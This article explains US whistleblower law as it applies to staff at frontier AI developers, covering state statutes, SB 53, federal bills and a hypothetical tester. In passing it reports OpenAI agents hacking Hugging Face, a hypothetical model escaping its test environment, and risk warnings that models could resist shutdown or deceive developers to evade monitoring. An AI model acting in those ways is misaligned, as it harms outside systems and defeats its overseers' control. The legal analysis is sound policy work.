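# Whistleblowing on AI developers: legal protection, asylum and the risks to insiders

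## Who counts as an AI whistleblower, and whom an insider can tell

Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone who could act on it. The insider is usually an employee, who may tell a manager, a government agency or, at greater personal risk, a newspaper. In artificial intelligence, the term mostly refers to disclosures by staff of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These employees often learn of a dangerous result before anyone outside the company. American law protects only some of them from dismissal or a lawsuit if they disclose it.

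A complaint by OpenAI employees in July 2024 is a clear case of whistleblowing. According to *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), they complained that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The complaint relied on a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule that forbids companies to stop people from reporting possible violations to the SEC, which regulates American financial markets.

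Other acts are often called whistleblowing too. A leak is an unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, whatever its motive. Whoever posted the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) of Meta's LLaMA online in March 2023 leaked them but reported no wrongdoing. An employee who secretly sends a newspaper proof of a hidden danger is both leaking and whistleblowing. Public dissent doesn't require disclosing a secret. In July 2026, nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a petition for an industry-wide slowdown, according to three dismissed researchers quoted in The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* (2026). Someone who resigns in protest, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic in September 2026, may or may not disclose anything. Theft of secrets serves the taker or a rival, as when Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted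 in January 2026, took the company's AI trade secrets.

The parties often disagree about which of these has happened. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers around 1 October 2026. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, while they say it punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers.

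### At-will employment and retaliation

In nearly all of the United States, employment is at will by default, which means a company may dismiss someone for any reason that no law forbids. An employee who is dismissed after raising an alarm therefore needs a law that forbids punishment for that disclosure. Showing that the dismissal was unfair, or even that the alarm was justified, is not enough. A protected disclosure is one that meets the conditions of a statute forbidding such punishment.

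Wilson and colleagues count 44 states where courts have also made a "public policy exception", under which an employer may not dismiss someone for a disclosure in the public interest. They add that courts have required the employee to identify a specific statute that the employer violated, so the exception is little help to someone whose concern is a legal but dangerous product.

Retaliation is harm that an employer inflicts because of a disclosure. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, forbids retaliation by dismissal, demotion, suspension, threats or harassment. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, would add punitive transfers, reduced duties and withheld promotions or training. (Both authors campaign for stronger protection and worked on the 2025 paper by Wilson and colleagues.) Forms less obvious than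 dismissal may matter more in practice. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who said in an anonymous survey that using official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal, but one person's expectation does not show how often this happens.

### What was disclosed, to whom, and with what belief

Whistleblower statutes differ widely, but under all of them protection depends on the content of the disclosure, its recipient and what the discloser believed. Sarbanes-Oxley, for example, protects a disclosure only if it meets conditions on all three. The content must concern mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a breach of federal law on fraud against shareholders. The recipient must be a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, or someone at the company with authority over the employee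 or with power to investigate or stop the misconduct. The employee must also reasonably believe that the conduct is a violation.

The Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal civil servants, also protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A civil servant can therefore report a serious danger without identifying a violation of the law, which is why people who write about AI whistleblowing often cite the Act.

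A whistleblower's belief can be reasonable even if it is wrong. Ganz and Koch describe the test as whether a reasonable person with similar expertise, in the same circumstances, would believe the same. An auditor who suspects fraud can check the suspicion against accounting rules, but AI has fewer settled standards, and two competent researchers can disagree about whether the same test shows a danger. That disagreement gives an employer more room to call a belief unreasonable, though it also makes the employee's view harder to dismiss as foolish. Ganz and Koch also want statutes to state explicitly that a whistleblower's motive is irrelevant, because employers frequently use mixed motives to defeat valid claims.

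### The choice of recipient

An insider at an AI company can tell a manager, who may be able to fix the problem within days but may also have caused it, or the board of directors, which can overrule the executives. Outside the company, the insider can tell regulators, law enforcement officials, including each state's attorney general, or legislators, who can hold hearings and change the law. Another option is a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. An evaluator can understand technical findings that most officials would not, but it has no official power and usually depends on the company for access. The insider can also go to a journalist or publish the information directly.

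Whether the law protects a disclosure can depend on whom the insider tells, even when the facts are the same. Two cases from finance show how much difference this can make.

Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann audited computer controls at Boeing. From early 2007 they complained to management that the company's auditing practices might violate Sarbanes-Oxley. Later that year both talked to a reporter from the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer*, and Tides forwarded her internal emails and documents. The newspaper published its article in July, and Boeing dismissed both men that autumn for releasing company information. They argued that the statute protected their contact with the reporter because it covers employees who "cause information to be provided" to Congress or a regulator, and a press report may do that. Judge Barry Silverman (2011), in *Nicholas Tides, et al v. The Boeing Company*, rejected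 that reading for a federal appeals court. He reasoned that if it were right, almost any disclosure to anyone would qualify, and the statute's list of recipients would have no purpose. The auditors' earlier complaints to management were of a kind the statute covers, but Boeing said it dismissed them for their contact with the press.

Paul Somers told senior managers at Digital Realty, a property company, that his supervisor had removed financial controls in violation of Sarbanes-Oxley, and he said the company fired him for reporting this. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 finance law. As SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* (2018) explains, the Supreme Court ruled against him 9–0 because that act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC, and Somers had told only his own company. Sarbanes-Oxley does protect internal reports, but he had 180 days to complain under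 that law, and he sued after seven months.

The table compares the recipients of a disclosure under the three federal laws, assuming that the disclosure's content and the insider's belief meet each law's conditions. The entries for boards and evaluators under the two finance laws are inferences from the statutory wording, because neither case involved a board or an evaluator.

| Recipient | Sarbanes-Oxley (listed companies) | Dodd-Frank (securities violations) | Whistleblower Protection Act (federal civil servants) |
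|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes | Only if the employee has also told the SEC | Yes |
| Board | Probably | Only if the employee has also told the SEC | Not applicable |
| Regulator | Yes, if federal | Yes, if it is the SEC | Yes |
| Legislator | Yes, if in Congress | Only if the employee has also told the SEC | Yes |
| Third-party evaluator | No | No | Yes |
| Journalist or the public | No | No | Yes |

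The last column shows such broad protection because Congress protected "any disclosure" by a civil servant without listing recipients, and courts have applied those words to disclosures to the press. The exception is information that a statute specifically bars from disclosure or that an executive order keeps secret for defence or foreign affairs, such as the classified files that Edward Snowden gave to journalists in 2013. Employees of AI companies are not civil servants, so the column mainly shows what protection Congress could have given them.

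### Why AI is a harder case than finance or aviation

Finance and aviation have regulators with long experience of their industries. An airline employee who reports a safety problem is protected by a dedicated statute, and the Federal Aviation Administration can investigate the problem and impose sanctions. Outsiders can see far less of a frontier model under development. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal records after its AI agents hacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, but KJZZ notes that they could do so because OpenAI allowed it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that for now the AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This slightly overstates the labs' control, since Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. But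 if an incident never leaves the company's computers, there may be no outside victim to report it, and staff may be the only people who can.

Insiders have a good record of finding fraud. Ganz and Koch cite research in which whistleblowers exposed 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. It is unclear how far this applies to AI, because someone who finds fraud can usually point to a false entry or missing money, and to the law against it.

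Many of the harms that AI insiders fear break no law. According to Wilson and colleagues, the employees behind the 2024 OpenAI complaint therefore had to argue that the company's alleged failure to keep its public safety promises deceived investors and was securities fraud. Under that theory, staff at a company that built something equally dangerous but had made no promises would have nothing to report. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) discuss the same problem in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, using the Hugging Face attack as an example. They find it unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw that the model might escape its test environment and warned a government body.

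California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, protects certain employees who report a danger even if nobody has broken another law. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes that the law lists. Ben Gantt, writing on the labour-law blog OnLabor, gives the example of a chatbot that fosters emotional attachment and contributes to psychotic episodes, which is a real danger to health but probably not a catastrophic risk. A federal bill with a lower threshold was still pending in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

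A dedicated statute would not guarantee a quick investigation. Aviation has one, but Wilson and colleagues report that the federal investigation into Boeing whistleblower John Barnett's retaliation claim still took nearly four years.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

AI employees made this complaint themselves on 4 June 2024, in an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Of its 13 signatories, 11 were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked at Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who had risked losing his OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a promise never to criticise the company. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all stayed anonymous.

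They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems, have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and had only weak duties to share what they know with governments. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be at fault. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help, in their view, because it concentrates on illegal acts and many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked the companies for four commitments:

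1. to make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by blocking equity or other benefits that an employee has already earned;
2. to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation;
3. to let current and former employees raise concerns with those recipients and with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets;
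4. not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last request is the most contentious, and the signatories qualified it. They accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily. Even so, the request goes further than most reformers' proposals. Ganz and Koch advise American legislators against protecting public disclosure because it would be unprecedented in the United States. That can be true only of private employers, since courts have protected some civil servants who talked to the press. The letter also asked companies for promises, which may not change the at-will rule unless they become part of a contract or statute.

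### An example employee

A hypothetical case illustrates the difficulties. An employee tests models at a frontier developer in California that is not listed on a stock exchange. The employee is a foreign national whose work visa depends on the job, and who agreed in writing on joining not to disclose the company's confidential information. In several test runs, a new model got around the restrictions meant to keep it inside its test environment. The company then published a safety report on the model that omitted this result.

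The employee believes someone left the test result out to make the model look safer, but cannot prove it. A colleague may honestly have judged the test unreliable. Nobody has clearly broken a law, and it is uncertain whether the flaw could cause harm on the scale SB 53 requires.

The employee is considering four recipients. The manager could have the report corrected quickly, but reporting test results is part of a tester's job, and Ganz and Koch warn that an employer may call this "duty speech" and deny that it was whistleblowing. The state attorney general is one of the channels that SB 53 names, so the doubt there is whether the law covers the content of the disclosure and this employee's job. An evaluator such as METR could best judge whether the test was sound, but talking to it may breach the non-disclosure agreement unless the company has approved the conversation. A newspaper could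 publicize the omission fastest, but the Boeing auditors' case shows how little protection an employee may have after talking to one. Dismissal would also put the visa at risk, and the employee might have to leave the country before a court heard the case.

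## General American employment law: reporting a crime or reporting a danger

Congress has passed whistleblower laws for one industry or one kind of misconduct at a time, often after a disaster, and has never passed one for private companies in general. Sayidali and colleagues describe this pattern in finance, where Dodd-Frank followed the 2008 crisis. Wilson and colleagues list separate statutes for aviation, food safety, environmental protection, nuclear power and mining. Some industry statutes protect reports of danger as well as crime. For instance, the law protects railway employees who report "a hazardous safety or security condition". Bullock and Arnold (2025) cite this provision in their advice to California, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. AI has no federal equivalent, although a bill is pending, so AI employees have to rely on laws written for other problems.

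Of these laws, the most likely to matter are the general whistleblower laws of California, New York and Illinois and three federal laws against fraud. The California law and the three federal laws require the employee to suspect that somebody broke the law. The New York and Illinois laws also protect employees who report a danger.

| Law | Whom it protects | What the report must concern | Who may receive it |
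|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees, public and private | A breach of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule | A superior; a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem; a government or law enforcement agency |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor; a public body, including Congress |
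| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees of any organisation with staff in Illinois | A breach of state or federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety | A supervisor, officer or board member; a government or law enforcement agency; a court or official inquiry |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Employees of listed companies and many of their subsidiaries | Certain frauds, or a breach of an SEC rule | A superior or internal investigator; a federal agency; Congress |
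| Dodd-Frank | People who report to the SEC | A breach of securities law | The SEC |
| False Claims Act | Employees, contractors and agents | False claims for federal money | A manager; the government; a court, through a sealed lawsuit |

None of the six gives an employee dependable protection for going to a journalist.

### California: any breach of law, but only a breach

California's law matters most in practice because OpenAI, Anthropic and several of their rivals have their headquarters there. Section 1102.5 protects employees who have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information they report discloses a violation of almost any kind, including breaches of consumer or environmental law as well as fraud (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024). Bullock and Arnold point out that a new law protecting AI employees only when they report lawbreaking would therefore add little in California.

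The section applies whether or not the disclosure is part of the employee's job, so an employer cannot argue that "duty speech" is unprotected. It also forbids employers from punishing someone because they believe that person has made or may make a disclosure, and it protects an employee who refuses to take part in something unlawful. A developer that takes on workers through a staffing firm may also count as their employer.

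The section protects testimony to a public body that is holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry. That would cover answering questions at a legislative hearing, but might not cover an unprompted letter to a single legislator.

The law's largest gap is that it does not protect employees who report a danger when no law has been broken. CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a staff notice from a California state university, adds unsafe working conditions to the list of things an employee may report. That category covers the safety of staff, so it would not help someone who thinks a model endangers the public.

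Another weakness of Section 1102.5 is its exception for trade secrets. The section does not stop an employer from acting against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secret information, and a developer could argue that an unpublished test result is a trade secret. Wilson and colleagues answer that a finding of substantial risk need not be a trade secret, even if the company's safety methods are. The distinction is sensible, but an employee may have trouble proving the finding without describing the method.

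### New York and Illinois: danger is enough

Published guides disagree about which states protect reports of danger. Sayidali and colleagues name only New York. Bullock and Arnold cite Illinois, but the legal information site FindLaw describes Illinois whistleblower law as protecting only state and local government employees.

The statutes show that Bullock and Arnold are right. FindLaw's summary covers a separate Illinois act for public employees. The Whistleblower Act, as amended by Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867* from 1 January 2025, defines an employer to include any corporation or partnership with at least one employee in the state. Its section 15, set out in Illinois General Assembly's *Retaliation for certain disclosures prohibited*, covers a practice that breaks the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". At least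 two states therefore protect private employees who report a danger, which fits Ganz and Koch's statement that "only a few" do.

New York used to protect employees only if they could prove that the employer had actually broken a law and that the breach had created a danger, as the court explained in Midpage's *Quirk v. Emergency Housing Group* (2003). The current law, in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* (2022), requires only a reasonable belief that there was a violation or a danger.

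Unlike Illinois, New York still requires employees to make a good faith effort to tell a supervisor, and to give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem, before they go to a public body. They can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe the supervisor would conceal the problem or already knows about it and will not act. Further exceptions cover physical harm and the welfare of children.

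Which supervisor an employee tells may also matter. New York's definition of a supervisor covers whoever directs the employee's work and managers with authority to correct "the violation of the law, rule or regulation". Someone who reports a danger that breaks no law is therefore safer telling their own boss than an executive in another department. Illinois avoids this problem by naming officers and board members as recipients of reports.

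The two states also set different standards for the whistleblower's belief: New York requires it to be reasonable, while Illinois requires a "good faith belief", which ordinarily means an honest one. An AI tester who sincerely misreads an ambiguous experiment might therefore be better protected in Illinois, though a court could still treat a wildly unreasonable belief as evidence of bad faith.

It is harder to predict which AI risks a court would call a substantial and specific danger. In *Katz v. Quality Building Services* (FindLaw), a New York appeals court held that an employer's alleged failure to check whether job applicants could legally work was not such a danger. The case arose under the old law, but the current law uses the same words about danger. Sayidali and colleagues say that courts applying the similar federal standard for civil servants have not required a catastrophe. A tester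 who can show that a particular model attacked outside systems in a particular experiment has a much better claim than one who thinks the company is moving too fast.

### The federal fraud laws and their rewards

Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of fraud, so it does not cover a report that a model is dangerous unless the report also alleges fraud, even at a listed company. OSHA, the federal agency that handles complaints under the statute, reproduces its text in *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*. The statute applies to companies that have registered securities under section 12 of the Securities Exchange Act or must file reports under section 15(d), and to any subsidiary whose finances appear in the parent's consolidated accounts. Google DeepMind's American staff can therefore rely on it, because the parent company, Alphabet, is listed.

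The statute also forbids retaliation by a listed company's contractors, subcontractors and agents. An unlisted AI developer that works for a listed client might fall into one of these categories, but that would be a weak basis for protecting an employee whose safety report had nothing to do with the client. If the statute does cover an employee, the employer cannot use an earlier employment agreement to force the dispute into private arbitration.

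Dodd-Frank applies whether or not a company is listed on a stock exchange. Unlisted companies also sell shares, and defrauding their investors is securities fraud, which is how OpenAI staff could complain to the SEC in 2024. But under the Supreme Court's ruling against Paul Somers, the act does not protect employees who report only to their company. Appeals courts had disagreed on this until then, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Dodd-Frank Act Whistleblower Protections*.

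The ruling means that an employee who tells a manager about securities fraud and loses the job before contacting the SEC has no retaliation claim under Dodd-Frank. Sarbanes-Oxley would still apply if the company were listed; otherwise the employee would need a state law.

Dodd-Frank also rewards whistleblowers. Someone who voluntarily gives the SEC original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. On a $50 million penalty, that is $5 million to $15 million. The three state laws set much smaller civil penalties for retaliation, up to $10,000 in California and New York and $10,000 in Illinois, where the employee may also get up to $10,000 in extra damages. Ganz and Koch give self-reported median pay for Anthropic engineers as about $557,000 a year, so $10,000 is roughly a week's income. Employees who win can also recover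 lost wages. But someone who warns about a dangerous model gets no SEC award unless the warning also exposes a securities violation, so the awards are no substitute for protection.

The False Claims Act applies when a company deceives the federal government to get paid. A private person can sue on the government's behalf, filing the complaint under seal so that officials can investigate before the company learns of it. The person who sues normally receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government takes over the case, and 25 to 30 percent if it does not. The Act also forbids retaliation for lawful efforts to stop a violation. It does not specify who must receive a report, and courts have treated complaints to managers as protected.

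### How a safety concern becomes a legal one

All four laws that require a breach can still protect a safety report if the company has deceived someone about the danger. The deception is then the breach, and the dangerous test result is the evidence for it.

Investors may be the ones deceived, as the 2024 OpenAI complaint alleged. A listed developer tells investors much more about safety, as Anthropic's stock-market filing shows. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company told investors it regularly judges whether a model is safe enough to release, and could not guarantee it would correctly identify capabilities it should restrict. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its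 systems are safe. If executives at any listed developer made such a promise and then released a model that their own staff had found unsafe, an employee could plausibly suspect securities fraud.

The same documents can weaken the claim. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* recounts warnings that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models could resist shutdown or gain access to other companies' systems. An investor who read those pages could hardly argue that the company failed to disclose the risk. But a warning that something could happen may still mislead if the company knows it has already happened. Courts tend to treat general assurances of care as too vague to deceive anyone, so an employee has a stronger claim when reporting a specific false statement, such as saying that a model passed a test it failed.

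A developer might also deceive its customers. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and California has its own laws against false advertising. The federal act does not protect employees who report a breach from retaliation, but section 1102.5 covers suspected violations of any federal or state statute. A Californian employee who reasonably believes that a developer is selling a product with false safety claims therefore has some protection when reporting this to a manager or an agency. The New York and Illinois laws would cover the same report.

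If the customer is a federal agency, the False Claims Act may apply. For example, if a contract requires a developer to disclose every test in which its model escaped its restrictions, and the developer conceals one and then sends an invoice, that invoice may be a false claim. The omission must be material to the government's decision to pay, a standard the Supreme Court called demanding in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). If the agency knew about the escape and paid anyway, the payment would be strong evidence that the omission was not material.

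This route depends heavily on what the company has promised. Bullock and Arnold raise a similar objection to protecting only those who report breaches of company policy, because this would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. A law that protects reports of danger avoids the problem because it applies regardless of what the company has promised.

### What changes when a company lists its shares

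Anthropic's staff gained Sarbanes-Oxley protection in November 2026. The company's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had gone public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

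OpenAI has not gone public. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that the company had moved its expected offering to the first half of 2027. EconoTimes is a small outlet, but its report is consistent with what OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at a conference on 4 November, that he thought the company would probably be ready to list in 2027 (UA.News, *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*).

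A stock market listing mainly gives staff more people to whom they can safely report fraud. An Anthropic employee who suspects that the company has misled its shareholders can now safely report it to anyone Sarbanes-Oxley allows, including a manager. An OpenAI employee with the same suspicion has federal protection under Dodd-Frank only after telling the SEC, though section 1102.5 would protect a report to a manager if the employee works in California.

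The date of the dismissal can decide whether Sarbanes-Oxley protects an employee. The statute binds companies that have registered securities or a duty to file reports, and applying to list does not by itself meet either condition. An Anthropic employee dismissed in early October, before the company's offering took effect, would probably have no claim. Someone who reported fraud in October and lost the job in December might have one, because the statute restricts what a covered company may do and does not expressly require the report to come after the listing. Unlisted companies usually fall outside the statute because registration generally accompanies a listing, but one with enough shareholders may have to register its shares anyway.

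### The example employee under these laws

The tester at the unlisted Californian developer has to rely mainly on section 1102.5, and the outcome depends on what the disclosure alleges. The section does not apply if the tester tells the manager only that the new model can get around its restrictions and is dangerous, because that does not allege a breach of the law. Saying that the published safety report misleads customers about the model does allege a breach.

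The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the conduct is illegal, and simply calling it illegal is not enough. An employee who has seen both the test results and the published report has good evidence that something is missing. The company could reply that a colleague honestly judged the test unreliable, or that the report was never part of its marketing. SB 53 may offer a more direct argument. It prohibits certain misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee who suspects a breach of it suspects a breach of a state statute.

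If the employee has reasonable cause, they can tell the manager or the state attorney general, even though reporting test results is part of their job. METR and the newspaper are not on the list of recipients, and the company may claim that the result is a trade secret no matter who receives it.

Federal law adds little protection. Sarbanes-Oxley does not cover the employee because the developer is unlisted. Dodd-Frank would help only if the employee reasonably believed that the omission deceived investors and reported it to the SEC. The False Claims Act would apply only if a federal customer had paid for the model and the missing result would have mattered to that customer.

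If the same tester worked in the developer's New York office, they could report the danger itself. They would need a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific, and they would normally have to tell a supervisor before going to any public body. If they had good reason to think that the supervisor had left the result out on purpose, the exception for concealment would probably let them report straight to the authorities.

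## American laws and bills written for AI developers

California's SB 53 partly fills the gap that section 1102.5 leaves by protecting some employees who report a danger that breaks no law. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of the act sets out what frontier developers must publish about safety. The whistleblower clauses are in the Labor Code, from section 1107 onwards. A California Assembly analysis lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters, and two technology business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, among its opponents.

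Congress has passed nothing similar. The leading federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover far more people and more kinds of danger, but will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Which employees SB 53 covers

The act applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

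Within these companies, the act protects only a "covered employee", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) defines as an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that results in injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.

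The definition excludes contractors and most of a developer's staff, such as salespeople and the engineers who keep the data centres running. It will be hard to tell whether some employees, such as a researcher who trains models and sometimes helps with safety tests, are "responsible" for assessing risk. A court would look at their job descriptions, which the company writes.

### What they may report

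A covered employee may report the developer if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

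- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up across many users, even if the total is far above 50. The act also excludes harm from information publicly available elsewhere in similar form and from lawful federal government activity. An employee who objected to a lawful military use of a model therefore could not rely on this clause.

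But the employee doesn't have to show that 50 people will probably die. A small chance of a very large disaster could be a material risk, although the act doesn't specify a minimum probability.

SB 53 protects employees who report that a developer has broken the act, even when the risk falls below this threshold. Sayidali and colleagues overlook this protection, which may prove more useful, when they describe the act as protecting safety disclosures only if the risk reaches the threshold. The act requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. If a company commits in its framework to running a certain test before every release and then skips it, an employee can report a breach of the act without predicting any deaths.

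A large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. No frontier developer, large or small, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

### Permitted recipients and the anonymous channel

The employee may tell the California attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. A developer may not punish these disclosures and may not make or enforce a contract that prevents them. The employee can also make them through the attorney general's whistleblower hotline.

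The list has odd gaps. A company lawyer who could stop a release may not qualify, because the lawyer usually has no authority over the tester and may not be a covered employee. The act does not define "federal authority", so it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts. The list also omits California's Office of Emergency Services, even though developers must report critical safety incidents to it and the public may too.

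Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says the company must update the reporting employee monthly on its investigation and share summaries with officers and directors quarterly. If the report accuses an officer or director, the company need not show it to that person. Greenberg Traurig refers to "employers" in general, but according to the bill's official digest, reproduced by Plural Policy, only large frontier developers must provide the channel.

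An employee using the channel needs only a good-faith belief that there is a danger or a breach, so someone who is honestly worried but has thin evidence could start there. Anonymity may offer little protection, however, if, for example, only three people saw the test result being reported. If the company identifies and dismisses the employee, it could argue that they lacked the reasonable cause that the ban on retaliation requires.

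*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) gives the act credit for its secure reporting channel and for requiring companies to post employees' rights at work, though these measures help only if employees use them. From January 2027, the attorney general must produce a yearly report with anonymised information on disclosures by covered employees, which may provide the first evidence of how many employees use the protections.

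### Remedies

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. They must show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, and the developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for reasons unrelated to the disclosure. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. Temporary relief could matter more than eventual damages to someone whose visa depends on the job.

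SB 53's whistleblower clauses let a court award legal fees to an employee who wins, but they set no amount of damages and offer no reward. The employee can also claim under section 1102.5, because SB 53 leaves other remedies in place. Unlike section 1102.5, the SB 53 clauses contain no exception for trade secrets, so a developer has a weaker argument that an unpublished test result was too confidential to report.

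### The example employee and a colleague

The tester at the Californian developer is probably a covered employee, since testing whether a model escapes its restrictions helps assess the risk of a critical safety incident. The act lists a model evading its developer's control as one cause of catastrophe. But the tester would also need reasonable cause to believe that the flaw could lead to a catastrophe, and a few test runs in a closed environment may not provide that.

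The tester is safer reporting the omission as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The company may not have broken the law if a colleague discarded the result in good faith, but the tester needs only reasonable cause to suspect that it did.

Suppose an engineer who maintains the company's servers sees the same test logs. SB 53 does not protect them, however serious the danger, because they do no safety work. Section 1102.5 still protects them if they report the misleading statement, but neither law does if they report only that the model is dangerous.

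The table shows where each of them could report that the company has broken SB 53. The last column applies only if Congress passes the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the report meets that bill's conditions on content.

| Recipient | Tester under SB 53 | Server engineer under section 1102.5 | Either employee under the federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymous internal channel | Yes, if the developer is large | No right to use it | The bill requires no channel |
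| California attorney general | Yes | Yes | Probably, as a law enforcement agency |
| Federal agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member of Congress | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| METR | No | No | No |
| Newspaper | No | No | No |

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier developers to publish safety information much as SB 53 does, but it has no whistleblower clauses. Employees there have to rely on section 740, which in most respects protects them better than SB 53 would, because it includes contractors and staff who do no safety work, and reports need not concern a catastrophe. Section 740 also covers reports of a suspected breach of the RAISE Act. However, New York does not require developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel or tell employees what happened to their reports.

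Illinois has a frontier AI measure, SB 315. Employees there depend on it less than Californians depend on SB 53, because Illinois's general Whistleblower Act already covers staff in any role who report danger.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S.1792, would give employees nationwide a similar right. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. A companion bill in the House of Representatives, H.R.3460, bans retaliation in the same words.

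It covers current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business that pays them. The employer need not be an AI developer, so a nurse could report a hospital that ignored a dangerous fault in its diagnostic AI. Workers can report to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to deal with the problem, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member of Congress.

The bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or other means. Weak protection of a frontier model's weights would qualify. A model's tendency to break out of its test environment would qualify only if it made the technology easier to acquire.

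An AI violation can be a breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI. A breach of SB 53 alone would not count, because SB 53 is a state law. An AI violation can also be a company's failure to respond properly when AI poses a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to the public's health or safety.

Sayidali and colleagues call this protection for employees who disclose a danger, but the wording covers only employees who report a failure to respond to one. If a tester told a manager about a serious flaw and was fired the next day, the company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond when the tester made the report. A court might well reject such a narrow reading, but Congress could prevent the argument by protecting reports of the danger itself.

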